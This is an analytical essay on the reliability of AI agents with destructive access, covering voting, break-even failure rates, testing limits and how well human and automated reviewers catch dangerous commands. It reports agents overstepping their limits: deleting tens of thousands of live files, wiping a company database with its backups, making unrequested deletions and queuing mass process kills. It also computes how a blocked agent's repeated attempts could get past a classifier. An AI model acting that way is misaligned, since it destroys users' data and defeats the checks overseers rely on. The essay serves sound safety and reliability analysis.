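Suppose two agents each complete 99% of their tasks. The first has an independent 1% chance of failing each time it runs any task, so a majority vote over three runs fails only 0.03% of the time. The second always fails on the same 1% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, so its three runs always agree and the vote still fails 1% of the time.

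The second agent is more reliable by a measure that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They score outcome consistency by averaging (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p̂* is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on any given task gets a perfect score of 1, while the first agent gets 0.96. Perfect consistency helps the owner learn which tasks to withhold, but it also means that a retry brings no new information.

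Core 59 also failed consistently, but engineers could get the right answer by moving the calculation to another core. The closest equivalents for an agent are using a different model or rewording the request. Rabanser and colleagues treat sensitivity to wording as a fault, because a customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription". But that sensitivity can also serve as a warning. If an agent chooses different branches to delete when the harness rewords a request, the request probably needs clarifying before anything runs.

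### No checksum for what the user meant

A checksum can detect corrupted data because the system calculated it while the data was still correct. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent has no such reference to check against. Only the user knows which branches they mean, and the agent must infer this from four words.

Several agents could all take those words to mean the branches on the shared server and vote to delete them. Their agreement would be evidence of how people usually use the phrase, not of what this user wants. Using more varied models wouldn't help much, because they would all lack the same information. A careful human colleague who got the same request and couldn't ask about it could make the same mistake.

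The usual signs of success don't show whether an agent deleted the right thing. If it deletes the wrong volume, the shell still correctly reports that the command ran, and the cloud provider's API correctly reports that the volume is gone.

Programmers can write quick checks for part of what the user intends. A harness could compare file lists to confirm that nothing outside the test folder has changed, which would have detected the damage to the 48,000 live files. A database could refuse any command that deletes more than 100 rows. Such checks work best where the limits are easy to state in advance, and they can't be used to determine which of two similarly named branches the user meant.

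Error-correcting memory repairs a flipped bit before the program uses it, and a storage system that finds a bad checksum can read another copy. But if an agent irreversibly deletes a file, a file comparison that runs afterward can only detect the loss. To prevent damage, the check has to happen before the command runs, or the agent has to work on a copy of the data.

### A million steps without an error

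*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that hardware-style error correction can work for language models. The paper uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models almost always failed beyond about six disks, which take at least 63 moves.

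The researchers gave every move to a separate call of a small, inexpensive model, GPT-4.1-mini:

1. The call received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It did not see the rest of the history.
2. The model returned the next move and the position that would result.
3. The system discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format. In early trials, both had been signs that the model was confused.
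4. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and passed that answer to the next step.

All 1,048,575 moves were correct, although the system required only a small lead in votes for each one. If a call is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the researchers measured, a system without voting would make about 1,000 errors over the whole task. Requiring a two-vote lead gives a 35% chance of finishing without any errors, and a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

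Voting depends on errors being close to independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. The test was small for this purpose, since each run would have contained only about ten errors. The full run did contain some shared errors. When the researchers kept long or badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and discarding those responses removed some of the shared errors. One step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. The researchers warn that in a long task, a single step with an unusually high error rate can make the whole process fail.

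The puzzle suited voting in ways that maintenance work doesn't. Each position had one correct next move under the strategy, so the system could compare answers by exact match. The prompt contained everything needed to find that move. The steps were all of the same kind, and the researchers knew in advance how to divide the task into them. No move took effect until the vote was over. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution (following a plan), not insight (devising one). They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the model also has to divide up the task itself, but multiplication too has only one right answer.

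Voting also needs the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. Suppose a request is ambiguous and the model misreads it 60% of the time. By the same formula, voting until one reading leads by three votes would raise the error rate to 77%.

An agent could still use votes for the mechanical parts of a job, such as copying the right identifier from a list into a command. Another advantage of small steps, as Meyerson and colleagues point out, is that each call needs only a narrow view of the system and little power to affect it. The harness can also stop when the votes on a deletion are split, though a unanimous vote is a much weaker reason to go ahead than a split vote is to stop.

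### Do hardware faults make agents more dangerous?

An agent's model runs on the same kinds of processors that sometimes miscalculate, so a hardware fault could in principle change a command. Silent corruption interrupted Meta's training run six times in about 21 million GPU-hours. At that rate, it would affect roughly one in 440,000 tasks that each used eight GPUs for an hour. The true rate is probably higher, because Meta's figure covers only corruption that stopped the run. But most corrupted numbers would leave the output unchanged or garble it, and very few would produce a valid command to delete the wrong thing. This risk is negligible compared with the risk that an agent misreads a request. Only an operator who needed a *q* of one in many millions would have to take it into account.

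Ordinary crashes matter slightly more, because they can cause a command to run twice. If a GPU fails while the model is writing a reply, the harness can resend the request and nothing is lost. But if the machine running the harness fails after a command has run and before the harness has recorded the result, the restarted agent may run the command again. Repeating "delete backup 14" does no further harm, but repeating "delete the oldest backup" deletes another backup.

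## How low must the failure rate be, and can testing show it?

The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. A company that knows roughly what a task is worth and what an accident would cost can divide the first by the second to get the highest failure rate, *q*, it could accept. Showing that an agent stays below that rate is much harder, because a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks will rarely turn up in a test of a few hundred.

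### The break-even rate

Let *b* be the benefit of giving an agent destructive access for one task, compared with getting the task done some other way. The expected loss per task is *q* × *L*, so access is worthwhile only if *q* × *L* < *b*, or equivalently *q* < *b* / *L*.

Suppose access is worth $50 per task and an unauthorised deletion costs $500,000 after whatever recovery is possible. The break-even rate is 50 / 500,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the company with 500 tasks a day would gain $25,000 a day and lose $500,000 about every 20 working days, so on average it would gain nothing. At a *q* of 1 in 100,000, it would keep 90% of the benefit.

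| Loss from one accident | Break-even *q* for a $50 task |
|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 10 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $50 million | 1 in 1 million |

Both inputs are easy to get wrong. The benefit should include only what destructive access adds. If the agent could prepare everything except the deletion, and an engineer could check and run the last command for $5 worth of time, destructive access is worth $5 and the break-even failure rate falls to 1 in 100,000.

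The loss, *L*, is an average over all accidents, including rare and very expensive ones. If nine accidents in ten cost $200 to fix and the tenth costs $5 million, the average is just over $500,000. A company that had seen only the $200 accidents would set *L* at $200 and conclude that it could tolerate an accident on one task in four.

### When expected value is too lenient

The formula weighs gains against losses over many tasks, which suits a company that can pay for an accident and continue operating. If one accident would end a business worth $10 million, then *L* is $10 million and the break-even rate is 1 in 200,000. An agent with a *q* of 1 in 400,000 would earn $25 per task after expected losses, or about $3.1 million over a year of 125,000 tasks. But the business would have a 27% chance of failing within a year and a 79% chance within five. An investor with small stakes in 100 such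 businesses might accept that risk, but a founder with only one probably wouldn't.

The founder can instead start from the chance of ruin they are willing to accept. If that chance is *r* over *N* tasks, *q* must be below roughly *r* / *N*. For a 1% chance over 125,000 tasks, the limit is about 1 in 12.5 million. This limit does not depend on the value of a task, so more profitable work does not justify a higher *q*.

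Expected value is also too lenient when other people bear part of the loss. PocketOS's accident harmed both the company and its car rental customers, who lost their booking records. If a company loses $500,000 in an accident and its customers lose another $4.5 million, the break-even rate for everyone together is 1 in 100,000. A company that counted only its own loss would still accept 1 in 10,000, unless contracts or courts made it pay for the rest. Customers might reasonably object even to a lower rate, because they bear the risk and someone else gets the $50.

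The developer of a widely used model has to consider the total number of accidents across all its users. If people ran 10 million sessions a day with destructive access, a *q* of 1 in a million would produce ten accidents a day, although each user might find the risk reasonable. A faulty update could also raise *q* for every customer at once, so many accidents might happen around the same time.

### What other fields demand

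IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two limits. For a protective system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is on failures per demand. A manual from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists these per-demand limits. For a system that acts more often or runs continuously, the limit is on dangerous failures per hour.

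| Level | Most failures allowed per demand | Most failures allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

A safety integrity level (SIL) figure is meaningful only with its unit, which is either failures per demand or failures per hour. Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ without a unit, and this matches neither the per-demand limit nor the per-hour limit.

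An automated reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's did in Anthropic's test, would not meet SIL 1's per-demand limit. But the imagined company's reviewer would face a dangerous action about every 20 working days, so the hourly limit applies instead. With this reviewer, the company has an accident about every 118 working days, or roughly one per 4,000 hours, counting nights and weekends. That rate is more than 20 times SIL 1's hourly limit. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the standard was not written for customer databases.

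Aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may contribute no more than one accident per billion hours. Such a failure should not be expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2024).

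The target of one failure in a billion hours is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher. An agent with a *q* of 1 in 10,000 on hour-long tasks fails 100,000 times as often as the target allows.

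Littlewood and Strigini also note that the aviation figure excluded software faults. Regulators required software developers to follow a demanding process instead of measuring the software against the figure. In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini recall summing up this position by saying that the rules require a very low failure probability, that nobody can prove a system achieves it, and that regulators therefore certify the system by some other, insufficient method. They admit that some people called this a caricature.

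Online services usually set looser targets. Many use error budgets, an approach Google popularised. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Its engineers can make risky releases while some of that allowance remains. Once it is used up, they hold back new releases until the service has been stable for long enough.

An error budget works for temporary failures that do little lasting damage. A company could set a monthly limit on mistakes it can reverse, such as wrongly deleted branches that can be restored from git, and withdraw the agent's access when it exceeds that limit. This doesn't work for the only copy of a database, because the first failure could lose all the data.

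Aviation's structural rules carry over to agents better than its numbers do. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, states that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. Designers must also assume further failures on the same flight, including hidden ones, unless the combination is extremely improbable. PocketOS's setup would have failed such a test whatever the value of *q*, because one API call removed both the database and its newest backups.

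Numerical targets are harder to transfer to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody foresaw, and the systems around it keep changing. These problems are smaller when the job is narrow. For an agent that only removes merged branches from one repository, a company can define failure and list most of the situations the agent will encounter.

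### The dispute over nines

In *New Paper*, a post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) before reliability stops being a concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that. They expect each extra nine to be as hard as the one before, so going from 90% to 99% would take about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. For this reason, they reject a straight-line projection of the study's reliability score, which would reach 100% in three years.

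These nines measure task accuracy, so they don't set a limit on *q*. An agent with three nines fails one task in 1,000. If one in ten of those failures destroys something, they give a *q* of 1 in 10,000, and if one in 100 does, they give 1 in 100,000. Accuracy also doesn't count damage done in tasks that succeed.

Some writers on catastrophic risk ask for much higher reliability. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an essay about threats to humanity as a whole, argues that AI must be more reliable than any earlier technology because society will depend on it more. It argues that a safeguard that works in most situations will eventually fail, because AI will also encounter the others. A perfect record is necessary but not sufficient, since it covers only a tiny part of what the AI will encounter.

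The essay's reasoning about scale is sound for irreversible losses, as the arithmetic of many tasks shows, but it doesn't establish how low the failure rate must be. It also doesn't justify requiring unprecedented reliability when the loss is small, such as when an agent can only delete files that someone can restore in a minute. The essay's standard makes sense when *L* has no practical upper limit, as with human extinction, but the loss from most databases is limited.

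One commenter on the essay replied that the question is which parts of a system need many nines of reliability, and that some constraints could be guaranteed far better than the rest of its behaviour. This is the most useful of the three positions for destructive access. A company can accept an agent that completes 90% of its tasks while requiring that it almost never delete a production volume. The cloud provider can enforce that constraint by refusing the delete call, whatever the model outputs.

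The weakness is that someone has to think of the constraint and make it complete. The essay warns that countering every named failure mode still leaves the unnamed ones. The developer who lost 48,000 files had named the right constraint, but nothing blocked the route through directory junctions. Even very reliable enforcement of that incomplete constraint would not have saved his files.

Arguments about nines also go wrong when people measure reliability in different units. Another commenter estimated that human drivers crash roughly once per 100,000 miles and, since each mile contains several hazards, credited them with about six nines per hazard. The same crash rate is five nines per mile. It is less than one nine per year for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, because that driver has about an 11% chance of a crash each year.

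### How often do people destroy data?

People also delete the wrong things. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a standby database. He meant to empty a data folder on the standby server but ran the command on the main one. He stopped it within a second or two, when only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left. According to GitLab's postmortem, its regular database backups had been failing without anyone noticing. The company restored the site from a snapshot that the engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier, and lost the changes made since.

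Safety analysts have published estimates of human error for many kinds of work. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jeremy Williams introduced in 1986, includes these typical rates:

| Kind of task | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Changing a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 26%, or about 1 in 4 |
| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |
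| A familiar, well-designed and highly practised routine task | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |

These rates are higher than *q* because they include all errors, most of which destroy nothing. If one error in 30 destroyed something, an engineer with an error rate of 1 in 330 would have a *q* of about 1 in 10,000. HEART was also designed for industrial operations, and its figures are only rough guides to system administrators' error rates. But they make it implausible that people doing hurried, unsupervised work on live systems meet aviation standards.

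If a person would otherwise do the job, the calculation should include that person's accidents. Let *h* be the person's destructive failure rate. If the agent's and the person's failures cause the same loss, the agent is the better choice when *q* is below *b* / *L* + *h*. For the $50 task, an *h* of 1 in 20,000 raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,700. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993, writing that even a moderately dependable machine can reduce the risk where people are quite prone to failure.

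If agents match a person's accident rate per task but do more tasks, they will have more accidents. An engineer who does ten risky jobs a day with a *q* of 1 in 10,000 has an accident about every four years. Agents that do 500 a day at the same rate have one every 20 working days. The extra work has value too, but a company that planned its backups and insurance around one accident every four years would be badly unprepared.

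### Thirty thousand clean runs

If each test run independently has probability *q* of causing an accident, the chance that *n* runs all end without one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, as with a company's daily tasks. Butler and Finelli (1993) start from this model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* when they ask how long engineers would have to test software on which lives depend.

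Suppose a company tests an agent *n* times and sees no destructive failure. A high failure rate *q* is then unlikely, though *q* may not be zero. The usual upper limit is the value of *q* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *q* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs.

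| Claim about *q* (95% confidence) | Clean runs needed | Time for hour-long tasks, 100 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Existing benchmarks are too small to show that an agent's failure rate is low enough. OverEager-Bench had about 7,500 runs across all its products and models. Even if every run had used the same agent and none had contained a failure, the results would have supported only a claim that the agent's failure rate was at most 1 in 2,500.

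Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is expensive but possible, whereas the targets that Butler and Finelli considered are too low to test in practice. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a 10-hour mission, they calculate that testers would wait on average more than a million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They allow that a system may be testable even to this level if it receives few inputs in real use and testers can run it much faster than real time. Agents handle far fewer tasks per hour than a flight computer handles inputs, but each task can take minutes or hours to test, so this exception helps them little.

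Many good agents would also fail a 30,000-run test, because an agent has to be much better than the target before it is likely to pass. Even an agent with a true *q* of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one accident during the test. After one accident, the upper limit is about 4.7 / *n* instead of 3 / *n*, so the company needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

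Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that a system with a clean record will stay clean, starting from almost complete ignorance about its failure rate. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further period *t* without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), so the next period of equal length has only an even chance of being clean. Because *q* is unknown here, each clean run is slight evidence that it is low.

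After 30,000 clean runs, the imagined company would have only a 19% chance of getting through a year of 125,000 tasks without an accident. For a 95% chance, it would need about 2.4 million clean runs. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the agent could be more confident, but little of that confidence would come from the test. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such prior trust needs a scientific foundation.

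Fixing the faults that a test finds doesn't remove the difficulty of showing a low failure rate by testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault that only another long test would reveal.

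Some sources are less pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. That depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. For an agent with a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000, the number of test runs is probably not the main obstacle.

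### Why a clean test can still mislead

The rule of three assumes that the test runs resemble future work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody can yet use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Because *q* depends on how many tasks are risky, a test without failures on routine coding no longer supports the claim once the company moves the agent to storage cleanup.

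Testers can do fewer runs by concentrating on risky tasks. If one task in 100 is risky and the rest are harmless, 300 risky tasks completed without a failure support a claim that the agent fails on at most 1% of risky tasks, and so on at most 1 in 10,000 tasks overall. Supporting the same claim by testing on all kinds of tasks would take 100 times as many runs. But the company has to know how common risky tasks are and be right that the others are harmless. Testers would probably have classed a routine request to make a fresh test copy as harmless, but one such request led to a developer losing 48,000 files.

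Repeating a small set of scenarios doesn't help much either. An agent's attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so running 100 scenarios 300 times each provides far less evidence than running 30,000 different tasks. In the worst case, the agent always behaves the same way on a given scenario, and the 30,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 100, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 100.

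Agents also change more often than the systems that Butler and Finelli had in mind. A new model, a different system prompt or an extra tool creates a new agent, and results from the old one no longer apply directly. The imagined company would need 60 working days to collect 30,000 clean tasks from its own work, so it would never finish if it updated the agent every two months. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals because an agent's surroundings also change, as when databases move, API formats change or tool libraries get new versions.

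Finally, a run counted as clean may have done damage that nobody found. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini add that, now that computing is cheap, the number of tests matters less than whether the test equipment and the checker can be trusted. If a checker detects only half of all destructive actions, 30,000 apparently clean runs support a claimed failure rate of only 1 in 5,000. In Rahman and colleagues' audit of standard benchmarks, a pattern search missed 77% of unsafe actions. With a checker that poor, the same test would support only about 1 in 2,300.

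A developer with millions of users could collect enough runs in days if it could recognise accidents in its records. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that AI developers adopt measures such as mean time to failure. It describes finding consistent ways to collect and share failure data as a pressing question.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

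*PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that behaviour absent from tests can still occur after release, because people then use the model more often and on more varied inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if an event is much rarer than 1 in *n*, a plain sample of *n* outputs almost always contains no examples, so the estimated probability is zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

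One approach looks for tasks on which a model came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set:

1. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces it once in 200 attempts has a probability of 0.5%, although a single attempt would probably look safe.
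2. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a high score is.
4. They extend the line to predict the score of the riskiest query in, say, 90,000.

In 86% of cases, misuse forecasts based on 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors in a safety test. Across a wider range of settings, the forecasting method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

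The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and it fits its line to only ten points. Using it on agents would also take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular text directly from the model, without sampling hundreds of responses. A long agent run includes output from tools, and an agent can delete the wrong thing in many ways, so testers would probably have to repeat whole runs. Running 900 tasks 200 times each takes 180,000 runs, six times as many as the simple test for 1 in 10,000.

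Another approach, called splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose an agent lists the wrong folder in 1 in 100 runs, proposes to delete something there in 1 in 50 of those runs, and then skips a final check in 1 in 20 of those. Multiplying the three rates gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Testers could save the state of each run that reached the wrong folder, restart from there many times, and estimate all three rates without running 100,000 complete tasks.

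*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu found that one older method, searching for inputs that trigger the event, often finds none and so gives an estimate of zero. Another, which recombines parts of different activations, tends to overestimate the probability. They suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer an overestimate. Their experiments covered only single output tokens (words or fragments of words) in models with one to four layers, far smaller than the models that run agents.

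*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) works with larger models as well. The method pauses partway through generation, uses the model's internal signals to estimate which unfinished texts are most likely to end in the rare event, and gives those more of the remaining samples. In experiments on safety-related tasks, its estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling. Unlike methods that train a second model to look for failures, this method needs no extra training.

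All these techniques need an exact definition of the event being measured. *PosteriorBench* defines behaviours such as profanity or switching language by text patterns that a program can match. "Deleted something the user wanted to keep" has no such pattern, because it depends on what the files contained and what the user meant. The techniques also estimate a probability for a stated distribution of inputs, so a company that doesn't know which tasks its agents will face next year could get a precise estimate for the wrong tasks.

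## How much does confirmation help?

A reviewer who stops a share *c* of dangerous actions lowers the destructive failure rate from *q* to *q*(1 − *c*). If *c* is 99%, accidents become a hundred times rarer. If *c* is 10%, accidents fall by only 10%, and staff still have to answer the confirmation prompts. In tests published in 2026, reviewers caught from about 5% to about 90% of dangerous actions, depending on who or what reviewed them and how obvious the danger was.

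### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the experiment and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer.

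| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

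Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the automated reviewer alone. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. Those commands were apparently harder for people too, and shared errors like these also limit voting among models.

There is good reason to doubt that the 13.6% catch rate applies to people in general. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the stakes were the same throughout the session. However, testers who hurried may have got through more prompts, and so may be overrepresented in the later results.

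The automated reviewer's result also calls for caution. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in the article announcing that product as the new default. The article doesn't list the commands, and "clearly dangerous" ones are the easiest to recognise. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

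### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work, which suggests that the same people who approve nearly every command do read the plans. The 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, because people also reject plans for other reasons, such as disliking the proposed design.

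Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. These rules often cover a whole programming language such as Python, which allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. However attentive these users are, their *c* is zero for commands that run without a prompt.

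Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

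These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not estimates of *q*. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 100 but one auto mode session in 30, then 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.08% of all auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and the ranking would be reversed. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Manual sessions may therefore have involved more valuable systems, so a higher rate of serious harm in them would not show that manual review works worse.

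### Prompts that anyone can read

A shell command is hard to judge for anyone who doesn't know the syntax, and even a developer may not know what a project's scripts do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) avoided this problem by using prompts that described each action in plain language, including any amount of money or recipient. In this preregistered study, which had no corporate sponsor, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them.

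People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions, far more than the testers in Anthropic's study. There were only 18 prompts, and they were easier to understand. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, which gave people a reason to stay alert that developers don't have on a normal day. Even so, 12 of the 34 people in this group (35%) approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

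Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but would be welcome to many travellers. Yan's figure therefore combines cases where people failed to notice the extra action with cases where they chose to accept it. The day was also simulated, so nobody could lose a real timesheet.

A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had flagged. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of those seven. This group had fewer prompts than the first and spent longer on each (about 12 seconds against 8), yet did no better. When an automated reviewer flags actions for a person to decide on, the combined catch rate can be no higher than the person's.

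A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, and overall the group blocked only about 40%. "Ask" gave little protection because it only postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions that they covered. Yan added extra participants to this group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

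### How the automated reviewer decides

As Anthropic describes Claude Code's automated reviewer, actions such as reading files pass without a check, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to a classifier, a language model whose only job is to allow or block. The check has two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to the question of whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt.
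2. If the filter would block the action, the same model looks at it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. A fluent justification such as "the user approved this earlier" might sway its decision, and an attacker might have planted instructions in the tool output. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

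When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. The formula *q*(1 − *c*) leaves out repeated attempts. If an agent responded to each block with another equally dangerous command, and the classifier had an independent chance *c* = 0.83 of blocking each one, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way after a block, but the limit on blocks matters when Claude keeps trying dangerous commands.

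Anthropic's first results, from March 2026, came from two sets of real actions. The full check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions, though the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overstep that nobody noticed.

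In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite a branch's history, but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting history. Anthropic tried to correct this through the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

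The reviewer has also stopped some large accidents. In one long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

### One correct block in fifty

Because nearly all actions are harmless, a reviewer with a false alarm rate of only 0.4% can still block far more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Among a million actions, 100 are dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is about 4,000. Only 83 of its roughly 4,080 blocks (2%) are correct.

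This share depends mostly on how common dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous actions | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
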